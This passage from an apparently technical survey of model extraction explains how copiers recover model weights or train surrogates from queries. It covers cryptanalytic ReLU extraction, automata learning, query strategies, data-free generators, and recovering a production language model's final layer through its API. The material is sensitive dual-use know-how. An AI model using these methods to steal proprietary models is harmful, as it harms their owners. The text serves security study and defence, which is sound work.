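The copier knows this form but none of the numbers. It queries points along a line through the input space and looks for kinks in the output. Two queries on each side of a kink give the two slopes, and the kink is where the two straight pieces meet. One kink is at (1, 1), where the sum in the first neuron is zero.

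Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, measure how sharply the output bends there. For a small step $\epsilon$ in direction $\Delta$, the change of slope is

$$\frac{f(x+\epsilon\Delta)+f(x-\epsilon\Delta)-2f(x)}{\epsilon}=a\,|w\cdot\Delta|,$$

where $w$ holds the weights leading into the neuron and $a$ is the weight leading out of it. The second neuron doesn't switch at (1, 1), so its contribution cancels. In the direction of $x_1$ the formula gives 6, and in the direction of $x_2$ it gives 3, so the first weight is twice as large as the second. To compare their signs, the copier changes both inputs together. Weights with the same sign would give $6+3=9$, but the answer is 3, so the signs are opposite. The weights are therefore in the ratio 2 to −1. The constant follows from the fact that the sum is zero at (1, 1).

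The copier still doesn't know which side of the kink the neuron is active on. It can find out by moving in a direction that leaves the second neuron's sum unchanged. Moving from (1, 1) to (0.9, 1.1) doesn't change the output, while moving from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9) raises it by 0.9, so the neuron is active on the side containing (1.1, 0.9).

After repeating this for the other neuron, the copier can calculate what both neurons output for any input. The target's score is a linear function of these two outputs, so the copier can find the three remaining unknowns with three queries, as with the linear model. In practice, rounding makes the equations slightly inconsistent, so the copier uses more queries and solves by least squares, which picks the values with the smallest total squared error.

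The critical points of the first neuron form the line $2x_1-x_2=1$, which runs across the entire plane. Measuring the neuron at one point on this line therefore shows where it switches everywhere, so the method doesn't have to cover the input space. But this works only if the kinks are visible in the output. In the tent networks from the worst-case bounds, the last ReLU outputs zero almost everywhere and hides every kink outside the island, so knowing the form helps little there.

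For deeper networks, the copier recovers one layer at a time, starting with the first. A second-layer neuron's critical points form a bent surface in the input space because the first layer distorts it. Once the copier knows the first layer, it can calculate the second layer's inputs, and in terms of those inputs the surface is flat. The same measurements then reveal the second layer, and the copier repeats the process for each remaining layer.

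### From one hidden layer to eight

Jagielski and colleagues had used this approach on networks with one hidden layer. Carlini and colleagues made it far more precise and extended it to deeper networks. They treated copying as codebreaking, with the network as a cipher and its weights as the secret key. Their largest target had 100,480 parameters and one hidden layer. The copy's score differed from the target's by at most about $4\times10^{-8}$ anywhere in the unit cube of inputs. The deeper networks they copied, with two or three hidden layers, had at most about 4,000 parameters.

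This required knowing the number and size of the layers, being able to send any input, and seeing the full score, which the target computed with 64-bit arithmetic (about 16 significant digits). Later work has relaxed some of these conditions.

Deeper networks were harder to copy. Finding which side of each kink was the active one took time that grew exponentially with the number of neurons. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a faster method and applied it to a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, but they assumed that the copier already had the weights up to sign. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that attempts to recover the weights themselves failed beyond the third layer, and traces this to two problems. Inactive neurons contribute nothing at a critical point, so the equations there may not contain enough information. The copier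 can also mistake the critical points of a deeper neuron for those of the layer it is working on.

With fixes for both, Liu and colleagues copied networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, from the first layer to the last. In one trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they recovered 99.68% of the weights that can affect the output, but the few missing weights affect it on about a quarter of the input space. A count of recovered weights can therefore make a copy look much more complete than it is. When they doubled the width to 16 neurons per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

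Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, removed the need to know the network's size. Their method starts by assuming that a layer has one neuron, tries to recover the layer, and raises the number until the results fit. In one network, whose last hidden layer had ten neurons, the fitting error stayed above 0.0002 for every smaller number and dropped to about $4\times10^{-13}$ at ten. The method still relies on knowing that the target is an ordinary ReLU network in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer.

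Copying from labels alone is harder because the copier can't observe kinks in the score and has to look for bends in the decision boundary instead. The boundary is flat until a neuron switches, where it bends. The copier finds a point on the boundary by repeated halving, follows the boundary to a bend and measures the boundary's direction on both sides. Bends caused by the same neuron lie on one flat surface in the input space of that neuron's layer, and this surface gives the neuron's weights up to sign.

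*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) was the first paper to do this on trained deep networks without looking inside them. It uses the bends already collected to determine the signs. A neuron's weights contribute to the boundary's direction on the neuron's active side, so the direction varies more there in relation to those weights. In a separate test on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons each, this method gave the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons when the copier had everything else exactly right.

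| Work | Hidden layers | Answers | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 1 of 128 neurons | Scores | 3.0 million | Error at most $4\times10^{-8}$ |
| Carlini and colleagues | 3, of 20, 10 and 10 | Scores | 230,000 | Error at most $9\times10^{-8}$ |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 of 8 | Scores | 300 million | No missing weight matters on 75% of the input space |
| Shen and colleagues | 2 of 64, sizes unknown | Scores | 8.4 million | Error at most about $10^{-8}$ |
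| Ito and colleagues | 4 of 16 | Labels | 5.3 billion | 98.5% and 100% agreement |
| Ito and colleagues | 6 of 16 | Labels | 106 billion | 99.9% and 99.7% agreement |

The two agreement figures in each of the last rows are for a network trained on digits and one trained on pictures of clothing. Ito and colleagues measured agreement on 100,000 inputs of random noise, so the figures don't directly show how well the copies would do on digits or clothes. The queries would also cost far more than most copiers could pay. At Google's 2016 minimum price, the 106 billion queries for a network with some 14,000 parameters would cost about $53 million.

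### Finite automata

A finite automaton, such as a keypad lock, is a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each input moves it from one state to another and produces an output, so the output can depend on everything that came before. The target is now a function of input *sequences*, and a machine with few states can't treat all of the infinitely many sequences differently.

Dana Angluin's *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987) gives the classic method for copying such a machine. The copier can make two kinds of query. In a *membership query*, which is an ordinary query, the copier asks how the target responds to a particular sequence. In an *equivalence query*, the copier presents a complete candidate machine and asks whether it matches the target on every sequence. If it doesn't, the answer includes a sequence on which the two differ.

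The copier groups sequences that have led to the same outputs under every continuation tried so far, provisionally assuming that they lead to the same state. The groups become the states of a candidate machine. Each counterexample shows that at least one group contains sequences that lead to different states, so the copier splits that group and tries again. A target with $n$ states therefore takes at most $n$ equivalence queries. The number of membership queries grows only polynomially with $n$, with the number of possible inputs and with the length of the longest counterexample.

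However, no ordinary service answers equivalence queries. The copier can test the candidate on random sequences instead, but this gives only an average-case guarantee.

The W-method, which Tsun Chow published in 1978, can establish that a candidate copy is exact if the target has at most $m$ states and the copier can reset it before each test. If the candidate has $n$ states, the copier takes a sequence leading to each of them, follows it with every sequence of up to $m-n+1$ inputs, and ends with each sequence from a set $W$ that tells the candidate's states apart. If the target responds as predicted in every test, the two machines agree on sequences of any length. This works because the target can have at most $m-n$ states that the candidate lacks, and the middle part of the test is long enough to pass through all of them.

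With $k$ possible inputs, the number of tests grows as $k^{m-n+1}$. Suppose there are 10 inputs and the target may have up to three more states than the candidate. The copier must then try $10^4$ middle sequences of length four from each known state, as well as the shorter ones. For a candidate with five states and at most four sequences in $W$, this takes at most 222,220 tests. If the copier knew that the target had no extra states, 220 tests would be enough.

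The lock shows why the method can't avoid this growth. A keypad that has only ever stayed closed looks like a machine with one state, but with a four-digit code it has four, one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from zero to three. Here $m=4$, $n=1$ and $k=10$, and the formula gives 10,000, which is the number of possible codes. Each further digit multiplies the work by ten. The limit $m$ has to come from outside knowledge, since a lock with a longer code would pass every test.

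### Wrong assumptions and rounded answers

As with the lock, the answers used to recover a model are often poor evidence that it has the assumed form. Three scores at suitable points always fit some linear model of two inputs exactly, even if the target isn't linear. A fourth query can test the assumption, but if the target is linear except in a small region, the query reveals the exception only if it falls in that region. Exact copying therefore requires knowing the form from another source, such as the developer's documentation.

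A copier can detect some wrong assumptions about a model's form. In the experiments of Shen and colleagues, assuming the wrong layer sizes left a clear error. If a copier applies TRA to a model with a slanted boundary, the algorithm keeps cutting smaller boxes and never finishes, because no finite set of boxes has a slanted edge. The methods for ReLU networks fail immediately on networks with smooth neurons, which have no kinks to find. Researchers are also extending the methods to other designs. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026), for instance, deals with convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across an image.

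Rounding can make a copy inaccurate even when its form is right. If a linear model rounds its scores to two decimals, a slope measured between points one unit apart can be off by 0.01, and the predicted score 100 units away can be off by about 1. The copier can reduce this error by spacing the queries further apart. In a ReLU network, however, a long step may cross another neuron's kink, while a short step magnifies the rounding error. With scores rounded to four decimals and a step of 0.001, the calculated change of slope can be off by 0.2.

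Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding the model's scores as a defence. With scores rounded to two or three decimals, equation solving became less accurate but still did far better than training on labels alone. Path finding suffered more on classification trees, because rounding gives different leaves the same score and the copier can no longer tell them apart. Regression trees, which predict a number, were unaffected because the copier could identify the leaf from that number.

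Some neural networks have been copied from their output labels alone, so hiding the scores doesn't make recovery impossible. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) makes this point and also defeats a defence that trains the target to have neurons with similar weights. But these results come from small networks and precise arithmetic. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes that existing methods don't apply to its targets, which are larger convolutional networks that compute with 16-bit numbers, which hold only about three significant digits.

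Depth remains a problem even when the copying method can use more than the target's answers. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, gave their method access to gradients, the outputs of hidden neurons and even the target's parameters. In their largest artificial network, it still recovered none of the ReLU neurons in the deepest hidden layer. When they used Leaky ReLU neurons, which pass on a small fraction of a negative sum instead of blocking it, the method recovered between 51 and 57. This is likely because an inactive ReLU neuron erases information needed for copying, while a leaky one only weakens it.

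Errors in one layer also spread to the next. Neurons that almost never switch are one source of these errors. The copier can ignore such a neuron if it is always inactive, but one that is always active feeds into every later layer, and leaving it out distorts the weights that the copier recovers there. Ito and colleagues avoid this by working out the neuron's contribution from the critical points of the next layer.

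### One layer of a production language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) exactly recovered the final layer of two much larger models, OpenAI's older language models ada and babbage, for less than $20 in queries. They also determined the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo's final layer and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost less than $2,000.

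The method requires only that the final layer be linear. A language model ends by multiplying a list of internal numbers, $h$, by a matrix $W$ to get one score for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. In ada, $h$ has 1,024 entries and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so every list of 50,000 scores is a combination of the same 1,024 columns of $W$. If the copier collects the scores for 2,000 prompts, only 1,024 of the lists are independent of one another, and this number is the width of the layer. The service didn't return all the scores at once, but it let users raise the scores of chosen tokens, so the copier could make each token's score appear in the output and calculate its original value.

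The same lists give $W$ itself, up to an unknown change of coordinates. For any invertible matrix $G$,

$$Wh=(WG)(G^{-1}h),$$

so the scores can't distinguish $W$ from $WG$. This ambiguity does no harm to a copier who recovers the rest of the network in matching coordinates, but nobody has done that for a model of this kind. The layers that turn a prompt into $h$ remain unknown, and without them the copier can't use $W$ to predict the model's answer to a single new prompt.

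## How the queries are chosen

The exact methods work only when the copier knows the target's form. Other copiers have to train a surrogate, and the inputs they query determine where they have evidence about the target. Which inputs they can query depends largely on the data they start with.

### Data like the target's own

A copier can do best by querying inputs like those the target receives in use. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on two image classifiers, one that sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes and one that read house-number digits from the SVHN collection. The copier had all the target's training images but none of their labels, and could query only a few of the images. The table shows fidelity on test images.

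| Target | The surrogate trains on | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Queried images only | 53.6% | 74.0% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | All images | 88.8% | 91.4% | 94.0% |
| SVHN | Queried images only | 79.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| SVHN | All images | 96.4% | 97.5% | 97.6% |

The large gains come from MixMatch, a training method that also uses images the copier never queried. The surrogate predicts labels for these images, then trains on those predictions and on altered versions of the images. This works because images of one class tend to resemble each other. Once the target has labeled a few images "ship", the surrogate can extend the label to similar ones. In the CIFAR-10 test, the surrogate trained on 50,000 images, using the target's answers for only 250 of them.

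The extra images help only with inputs of the same kind. Photographs of ships and frogs don't show how the target would label an X-ray. Even for familiar kinds of images, the surrogate supplies the guessed labels, so they can't reveal unusual behavior in the target that no query has tested. Suppose the copier in the island example had a thousand unqueried applicants on the island. The surrogate would probably label them all "yes", because the answers around the island are "yes", and training on those labels would reinforce the mistake.

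The gains were smaller when Jagielski and colleagues copied the much larger ImageNet classifier with about 130,000 queries. Besides training the surrogate to match the target's answers, they trained it to recognise which way up the unqueried pictures were. This raised fidelity, measured more loosely on the top five labels, from 86.4% to 88.2% for the larger of two surrogates and from 84.2% to 84.7% for the smaller.

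Some copiers have data like the target's training data. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers train many current models on vast public data, and that copiers may hold similar collections.

More queries always raised fidelity in the classifier tests above, but this doesn't hold for every kind of model. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tested four methods of copying a language model with budgets of 100 to 10,000 queries. Fidelity fell sharply at 10,000 queries for the two methods that train on a fixed pool of the target's answers.

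### Unrelated public data

Someone copying a model without suitable data can send it whatever pictures are available. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, copied four image classifiers by sending each one 60,000 pictures from ImageNet, whatever the target's task was. They chose the pictures at random or adaptively, using earlier answers to decide which categories to send more of. They measured the copies' accuracy on the task, not their fidelity to the target.

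| Target's task | Target's classes also in ImageNet | Target's accuracy | Surrogate, random choice | Surrogate, adaptive choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 78.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 76.5% | 68.0% | 69.7% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 15% | 74.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 0% | 58.1% | 47.7% | 44.6% |

The surrogate reached its accuracy on birds even though the copier's pictures included almost none of the species. When the researchers used the target's own training images instead, roughly 6,000 of them, the surrogate's accuracy was only slightly higher, at 70.3%. Unrelated pictures can work because the target returns a score for every class. Even the scores for a picture of a dog depend on the features the target uses to tell birds apart. In a test on the 256 kinds of object, when the target returned only the label, the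 surrogate's accuracy fell to between 76% and 84% of what it had been.

These figures only loosely constrain the bird surrogate's fidelity on test images. Disagreement is again at most the sum of the two error rates and at least the difference in accuracy, so fidelity could be anywhere from 44.5% to 91.5%.

The target and the surrogate also both began as networks already trained on ImageNet. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) re-tested the method. According to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the method performed well provided that both models started from pretrained networks.

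The query pictures also have to be varied or similar to those the target was trained on. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate. The copy reached 93.5% when the queries came from CIFAR-100, which is drawn from the same larger collection as CIFAR-10. It reached at most 66.6% with pictures of house numbers and 37.2% with handwritten digits. *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025) reports a similar decline for networks that classify graphs, such as molecules, as the query data became less like the target's.

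### Random inputs

Random inputs can be generated without any data. They cover the input space evenly, which works well for a target model with a few numerical inputs, but almost all random images look like static.

Queries of pure noise can still be enough for an easy task. Truong and colleagues sent them to a house-number classifier with 96.2% accuracy, and the surrogate reached just over 84% on real house numbers. By the same reasoning as for the birds, its fidelity was between about 80% and 88%. They suggest that reading digits is simple enough for a network to learn useful features even from noise, and they don't expect this to carry over to harder tasks such as CIFAR-10.

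### Queries near the boundary

Queries far from the decision boundary often return the answer the copier expected, so many methods look for inputs close to the boundary. Papernot and colleagues (2017) start with a few real images and a rough surrogate. They change each image slightly in the direction that most affects the surrogate's answer, query the original model with the changed images, retrain the surrogate, and repeat.

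The resulting queries stay close to the starting images. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that copies trained on them classify much less accurately than copies made by other methods, since this method is designed to trace the boundary rather than reproduce the target's performance. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that the method succeeds only on small datasets.

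Counterfactuals can serve the same purpose. Aïvodji and colleagues used them to train a copy of an income classifier, and Oksuz and colleagues report that the copy had a fidelity of about 93% with 1,000 queries. The copier knew how common each value was in the data.

### What active learning saves

*Active learning* means choosing each query based on earlier answers. Each answer removes from the consistent set every model that would have answered differently. If the class contains the target, a query outside the disagreement region adds no information, because all the remaining models, including the target, give the same answer there.

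Suppose a target has one input between 0 and 1, and returns "yes" when the input is at least some threshold $w$. The consistent set contains every threshold between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" found so far, and this gap is also the disagreement region. If the copier queries random points, a surrogate's error is at most $\varepsilon$ once at least one query has landed within $\varepsilon$ of $w$ on each side. The chance that $n$ queries all miss one side is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so the chance of failure is at most $2e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

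$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For an error of 0.001 with 95% confidence, that is about 3,700 queries. Evenly spaced queries would take about 1,000.

An active copier instead halves the gap repeatedly, as with the boundary of a linear model. After $k$ queries the gap's width is $2^{-k}$, so $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ queries are enough to reduce it to $\varepsilon$. Ten queries leave a gap of 1/1024, just under 0.001. Each further query halves the error, whereas a copier using evenly spaced points would have to double its total number of queries to do the same.

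How much active learning helps in general depends on how fast the disagreement region shrinks. Steve Hanneke proposed a measure of this in 2007, the *disagreement coefficient*. Let $B(f,r)$ be the set of models in the class that disagree with the target $f$ on at most a share $r$ of the distribution $D$, and let $\mathrm{DIS}$ stand for the disagreement region of a set of models. The coefficient is

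$$\theta=\sup_{r>0}\frac{\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[x\in \mathrm{DIS}(B(f,r))\big]}{r}.$$

For thresholds and uniform inputs, $B(f,r)$ contains the thresholds within $r$ of $w$. They disagree only between $w-r$ and $w+r$, a stretch of length $2r$, so $\theta$ is 2.

If every remaining model disagrees with the target on at most $r$ of $D$, the disagreement region has probability at most $\theta r$. The copier draws inputs from $D$, which costs nothing, and queries only those in the region. A model that disagrees with the target on more than $r/2$ of $D$ must then be wrong on more than $1/(2\theta)$ of the queried inputs. By the average-case bound from earlier, about

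$$2\theta\,\big(\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)\big)$$

queries eliminate all such models and so halve $r$. This cost is the same at every stage, and it takes $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ stages to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. University of Washington lecture notes prove a version for infinite classes.

For a class of $2^{1000}$ models with $\theta=2$, reaching 99.99% agreement with 95% confidence takes about 39,000 queries chosen this way, or about 7 million chosen at random. *Active Learning* (Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz, 2010) describes this kind of saving as exponential. It occurs whenever $\theta$ stays constant as the required error shrinks.

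The calculation also assumes that the target always gives the same answer to the same input. If it doesn't, a single wrong answer can send the halving search into the wrong half permanently. The targets in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) partly randomise their answers, and one of the simulated copiers repeats each query and takes the majority answer, which uses up the query budget faster.

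### When active choice gains nothing

Now suppose the target returns "yes" only inside one interval, which may be anywhere on the line or missing. If it is missing, the target always returns "no", and the models that differ from it on at most $r$ of the line include one for every interval of length up to $r$. Together these intervals cover the whole line, so the disagreement region has probability 1 however small $r$ is. The ratio is $1/r$, which grows without limit as $r$ shrinks.

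Active choice doesn't help the copier find a first "yes". About $1/\varepsilon$ separate intervals of length $\varepsilon$ fit on the line, and a "no" at one point rules out at most one of them. For $\varepsilon=0.001$ the copier may need about 1,000 queries, the same as for an even grid. Once one query returns "yes", though, the copier can find both ends of the interval by repeated halving, which takes about 20 more queries. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016), in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, use this example to argue that learners should look for a first example by other means. Someone building a hate-speech filter, for instance, can search the web for examples that a random batch of text would almost never contain. Similarly, a customer might tell the copier about one strange refusal.

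The island in the unit square combines the two cases. Suppose the copier searches for the diagonal along the vertical line $x_1=0.22$, which passes through the island. The label is "no" at the bottom of the line and "yes" at the top. The first query, at $x_2=0.5$, returns "yes". The copier assumes that the label changes only once along the line, so it discards everything above that point, including the island between 0.70 and 0.75. Nine more queries, all below $x_2=0.5$, locate the diagonal on this line to within about 0.001.

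Ten queries along $x_1=0.1$ and ten along $x_1=0.9$ locate a straight boundary so closely that errors along it cover at most 0.1% of the square. The island covers 0.25%, so finding it would then reduce the copy's error more than perfecting the boundary would, even under uniform inputs. Finding the island takes up to 400 queries on a grid. If the copier knows that the island is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, fewer than 40 more queries will locate its edges to within 0.001.

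The copier doesn't know in advance whether there is an island. A query near the known boundary almost certainly improves the surrogate a little, while a query far from it usually returns the expected answer and seems wasted. A copier who always picks the query with the largest expected immediate improvement will therefore keep refining that boundary. The copier has to explore deliberately, and the share of queries to use for this depends on how likely the copier thinks islands are and how much missing one would matter. In the worst case, as Berner and colleagues proved, no adaptive rule avoids having to search everywhere.

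Orekondy and colleagues faced the same choice with real images. Their adaptive method could favor pictures on which the target was confident, pictures that brought up neglected classes, or pictures on which the surrogate was still wrong. When the pool of pictures included the target's own training data, using only the confidence rule worked best. The surrogate then reached 68.3% accuracy on birds with 10,000 queries, while random choice had needed 60,000. Favoring pictures on which the target was unsure, a standard rule in active learning, did worse because it picked irrelevant pictures. For example, a bird classifier is unsure about a picture of a ladder, but the surrogate learns little about birds from the answer. With unrelated pictures, none of the rules improved much on random choice.

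### Inputs made to cause disagreement

A copier with no data can also train a second network to produce the queries. In the method of Truong and colleagues, this *generator* turns random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The copier trains the generator to increase the difference between the target's and the surrogate's answers, and trains the surrogate to reduce it:

$$\min_{\hat f}\ \max_{G}\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\ell\big(\hat f(G(z)),\,f(G(z))\big)\Big].$$

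The two kinds of training alternate. As the surrogate learns to match the target on one kind of image, the generator shifts to images on which the two models still differ. The images don't have to resemble anything.

To train the generator, the copier must know how a small change in the image would affect the difference. This depends on the target's hidden parameters, so the researchers estimate it by querying an image, changing it slightly in a random direction and querying it again. One random direction gives a very rough estimate, but it was enough to train the generator. When they reversed half of these estimates at random, the surrogate's accuracy never rose above 20%. In their standard setting, two of every seven queries were used to train the generator and five to train the surrogate.

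The surrogate of the house-number classifier reached 95.2% accuracy after 2 million queries, so its fidelity is between 91.4% and 99%. The CIFAR-10 surrogate reached 88.1% accuracy after 20 million queries, so its fidelity is between 83.6% and 92.6%. Those 20 million queries would cost $10,000 at Google's 2016 minimum price. They don't include the queries used to find good training settings, to which the method appears to be sensitive. Jagielski and colleagues reached almost the same accuracy on a similar target with 250 queries, because they already had the right images.

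Later methods need fewer queries. Some train two surrogates and use the generator to find images on which the surrogates disagree, as *DeepTracer* (2025) and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describe. This is a practical substitute for finding the whole disagreement region, since nobody can list every network that fits the answers. But two surrogates can share a mistake. If both learn the plain diagonal rule, they agree on the island, so their disagreement doesn't direct the generator there. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) reports 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 2 million queries, with steadier progress than DisGUIDE, one of the two-surrogate methods.

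The largest reduction in queries comes from using knowledge of real images again. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) makes its queries with diffusion models, image generators already trained on large collections of pictures. With 5,000 queries, its CIFAR-10 surrogate reached 81.6% accuracy, while DisGUIDE reached 12.6%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. The queries are limited to the kinds of picture the diffusion model can produce, so the copier again depends on someone's choice of training data.

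Of these strategies, only training a generator against the target searches directly for inputs where the surrogate is wrong, but it needs a slope to follow. If the target's scores start to fall some distance outside the island, the difference between the two models grows towards it and can lead the generator there. If the scores change only at the island's edge, the models agree exactly everywhere around it, and the generator finds the island only if one of its inputs happens to land inside.

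## Measured agreement inside and outside the sample

Most copying experiments report the copy's accuracy, which still leaves a wide range of possible agreement with the original. Some researchers have measured agreement directly by giving both models the same inputs and counting how often their answers match. On ordinary test inputs, most of the copies described below matched their originals 77% to 99% of the time. In one of the experiments, researchers also used strange inputs and found much less agreement.

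### Training the same network twice

Jagielski and colleagues wanted to find out how far copying by training can go, as Jagielski and Papernot explain in *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’: Ask ‘Why?’*. They gave the copier nearly every possible advantage, including the target model's exact training images and knowledge of its architecture and training method. The target sorted small grey pictures of clothing, from a collection called Fashion-MNIST, into ten categories with about 90% accuracy.

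The remaining differences came from chance, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. The researchers could fix either or both by reusing the target's random numbers. Even with both fixed, two runs differ slightly because a graphics processor doesn't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding.

The researchers repeated each run ten times and measured agreement on the ordinary test images, adversarially altered versions of those images, and uniform random noise. The adversarial change shifted each pixel by about a tenth of its range in the direction most likely to make the target err.

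| Inputs | Same starting weights and order | Same order only | Same starting weights only | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial images | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Random noise | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

On test images, fixing the random choices made almost no difference to agreement. The disagreements were concentrated among garments that were unusual for their category. Two models that are each 90% accurate could disagree on up to 20% of the images, so 93% agreement is well above the 80% minimum.

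Rounding differences alone made the models disagree on about a quarter of the adversarial images and a third of the noise inputs. The copier already knew the target's full design, so better knowledge of it would not have helped.

Neither of the lower rows is a good estimate of agreement on unfamiliar inputs in general. The adversarial images were made to change the target's answer, so they test the target where it is most fragile. The noise figure may overstate how similar the models are, since two models that both classify most noise images as "bag" will agree on most of them even if they have little else in common.

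### Copying a network into an identical one

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained copies on the target's scores alone, without the correct labels. In many of their experiments, the copy had the same architecture as the target, so it could have matched the target perfectly by having the same weights.

The first test was an easy case, a small network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST. The target learned from only 200 images, which held its accuracy to about 85%. With the full training set it would have exceeded 99%, and any other good digit reader would have agreed with it almost everywhere. The copy learned from the target's answers to 60,000 digits and up to about 700,000 other handwritten characters. With enough of these, it agreed with the target on over 99% of test images. Two networks with 85% accuracy could agree on as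 few as about 70% of images, so the copy had also learned the target's mistakes.

The result was very different for ResNet-56, a much deeper network, trained on the 100 classes of images in CIFAR-100. The researchers added to the original training set up to 50,000 artificial images from a generator also trained on CIFAR-100. Agreement on test images rose as they added more, but it stayed below 80%. With few artificial images, the copy was more accurate than the target, but it lost some of that advantage as agreement rose.

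Copies of ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, did better. The researchers copied an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks into a single ResNet-56 and tried many ways of varying the training images. Blending random pairs of images worked best, reaching 86% agreement when combined with softened scores. Softening raises the small scores relative to the largest, so that the copy learns more from them. Ordinary crops and flips with the same softening reached 84.5%, so the choice of images mattered little.

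The gap appeared across several networks and datasets. Copies of a single ImageNet classifier agreed with it on 85.5% of test images, and copies of a five-network ensemble agreed with the ensemble on 88.4%. For networks that judge whether a film review is positive, the corresponding figures were 86.5% and 90.8%. Doubling the copy's depth raised agreement on CIFAR-100 by only 2 to 3 percentage points, which suggests that the copies' size does not fully explain the gap.

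### Too little information or a poor fit

Stanton and colleagues considered two main explanations for the low agreement. First, the recorded answers might contain too little information to narrow the consistent set enough, so many networks would fit them equally well but still differ on test images. Second, training might fail to find any network in the consistent set, so the copy would not reproduce even the answers it was trained on.

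The researchers tested whether more informative queries would make copies agree with their target more often. A target's answers on its own training images probably contain less information, because it has already learned to give the correct label for them with high confidence. The researchers therefore split the CIFAR-100 training images in half and trained the target ensembles on one half. Copies trained on answers to the unused half agreed with the target more often than copies trained on answers to the half it had seen. But the highest agreement was only about 85%, even when copies used both halves. Adding random noise or pictures of house numbers to the queries reduced agreement.

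The evidence for a poor fit came from testing the copies on their own training data. With ordinary crops and flips, a ResNet-56 copy matched the target almost perfectly on that data. With 50,000 artificial images added, agreement on the training data fell to 95%. Rotating the images, turning them upside down or changing their colors instead gave agreement between 80% and 90%. With all three changes combined, a copy of a single network matched only 60% of the answers it was trained to reproduce.

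Yet the copy agreed better with the target on test images when trained on the combined changes than when trained on some milder changes that it had fitted more closely. Varied queries can carry more information about the target and still be harder to learn from. Someone who chooses queries only by how well the copy fits its training answers could choose the wrong ones.

To find out why the fit was poor, the researchers took a smaller network, ResNet-20, and again trained a copy with the same architecture. The copy agreed with the target on 79% of its training data after 300 epochs (passes through the training images) and on 83.3% after 5,000. Adam, another common training method, did worse than the standard one.

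They then started the copy part of the way towards the answer. With $\theta_r$ for a set of random weights and $\theta_t$ for the target's final weights, the starting weights were

$$\theta_s=\lambda\theta_t+(1-\lambda)\theta_r.$$

For $\lambda$ up to 0.25, training ended in a poor fit, much as it did from a fully random start. At 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. The copy could therefore represent the target, but training reached it only when it started close by, and otherwise settled on a different, worse solution.

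Someone copying a remote model doesn't have its final weights, but they might know its initial weights, for example if its developer started from a public model. Stanton and colleagues tried starting the copy from the target's random initial weights. This didn't improve agreement on test images, which was 77.1% with shared initial weights and 77.2% without.

This is strong evidence that poor fit limits copies of these networks, but it doesn't rule out a second cause, that the training answers leave room for disagreement on other inputs. A ResNet-56 copy could match nearly all its training answers under ordinary crops and flips and still differ from the target on many test images. In that case, the copy's answers on those images depended on its inductive bias.

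### Longer training and more data

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) are more optimistic in *Knowledge distillation*. They argue that copying works if the target and the copy always receive exactly the same version of an image, including any crop or blend, and if training lasts far longer than usual. Their copies of a large image classifier eventually matched its accuracy on four smaller datasets, and on one of these they trained for up to a million epochs without the copy getting worse.

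On ImageNet, one copy reached 82.3% accuracy after 9,600 epochs, compared with 83.0% for its target. The study measured only accuracy, and with these two figures the copy could agree with its target on anywhere from about 65% to 99% of the test images. Stanton and colleagues tried the same techniques, including identical inputs for copy and target, blended images and longer training, and still found a large gap in agreement. But they trained their ImageNet copies for only 90 epochs, so a copy trained for much longer might match its target better than theirs did.

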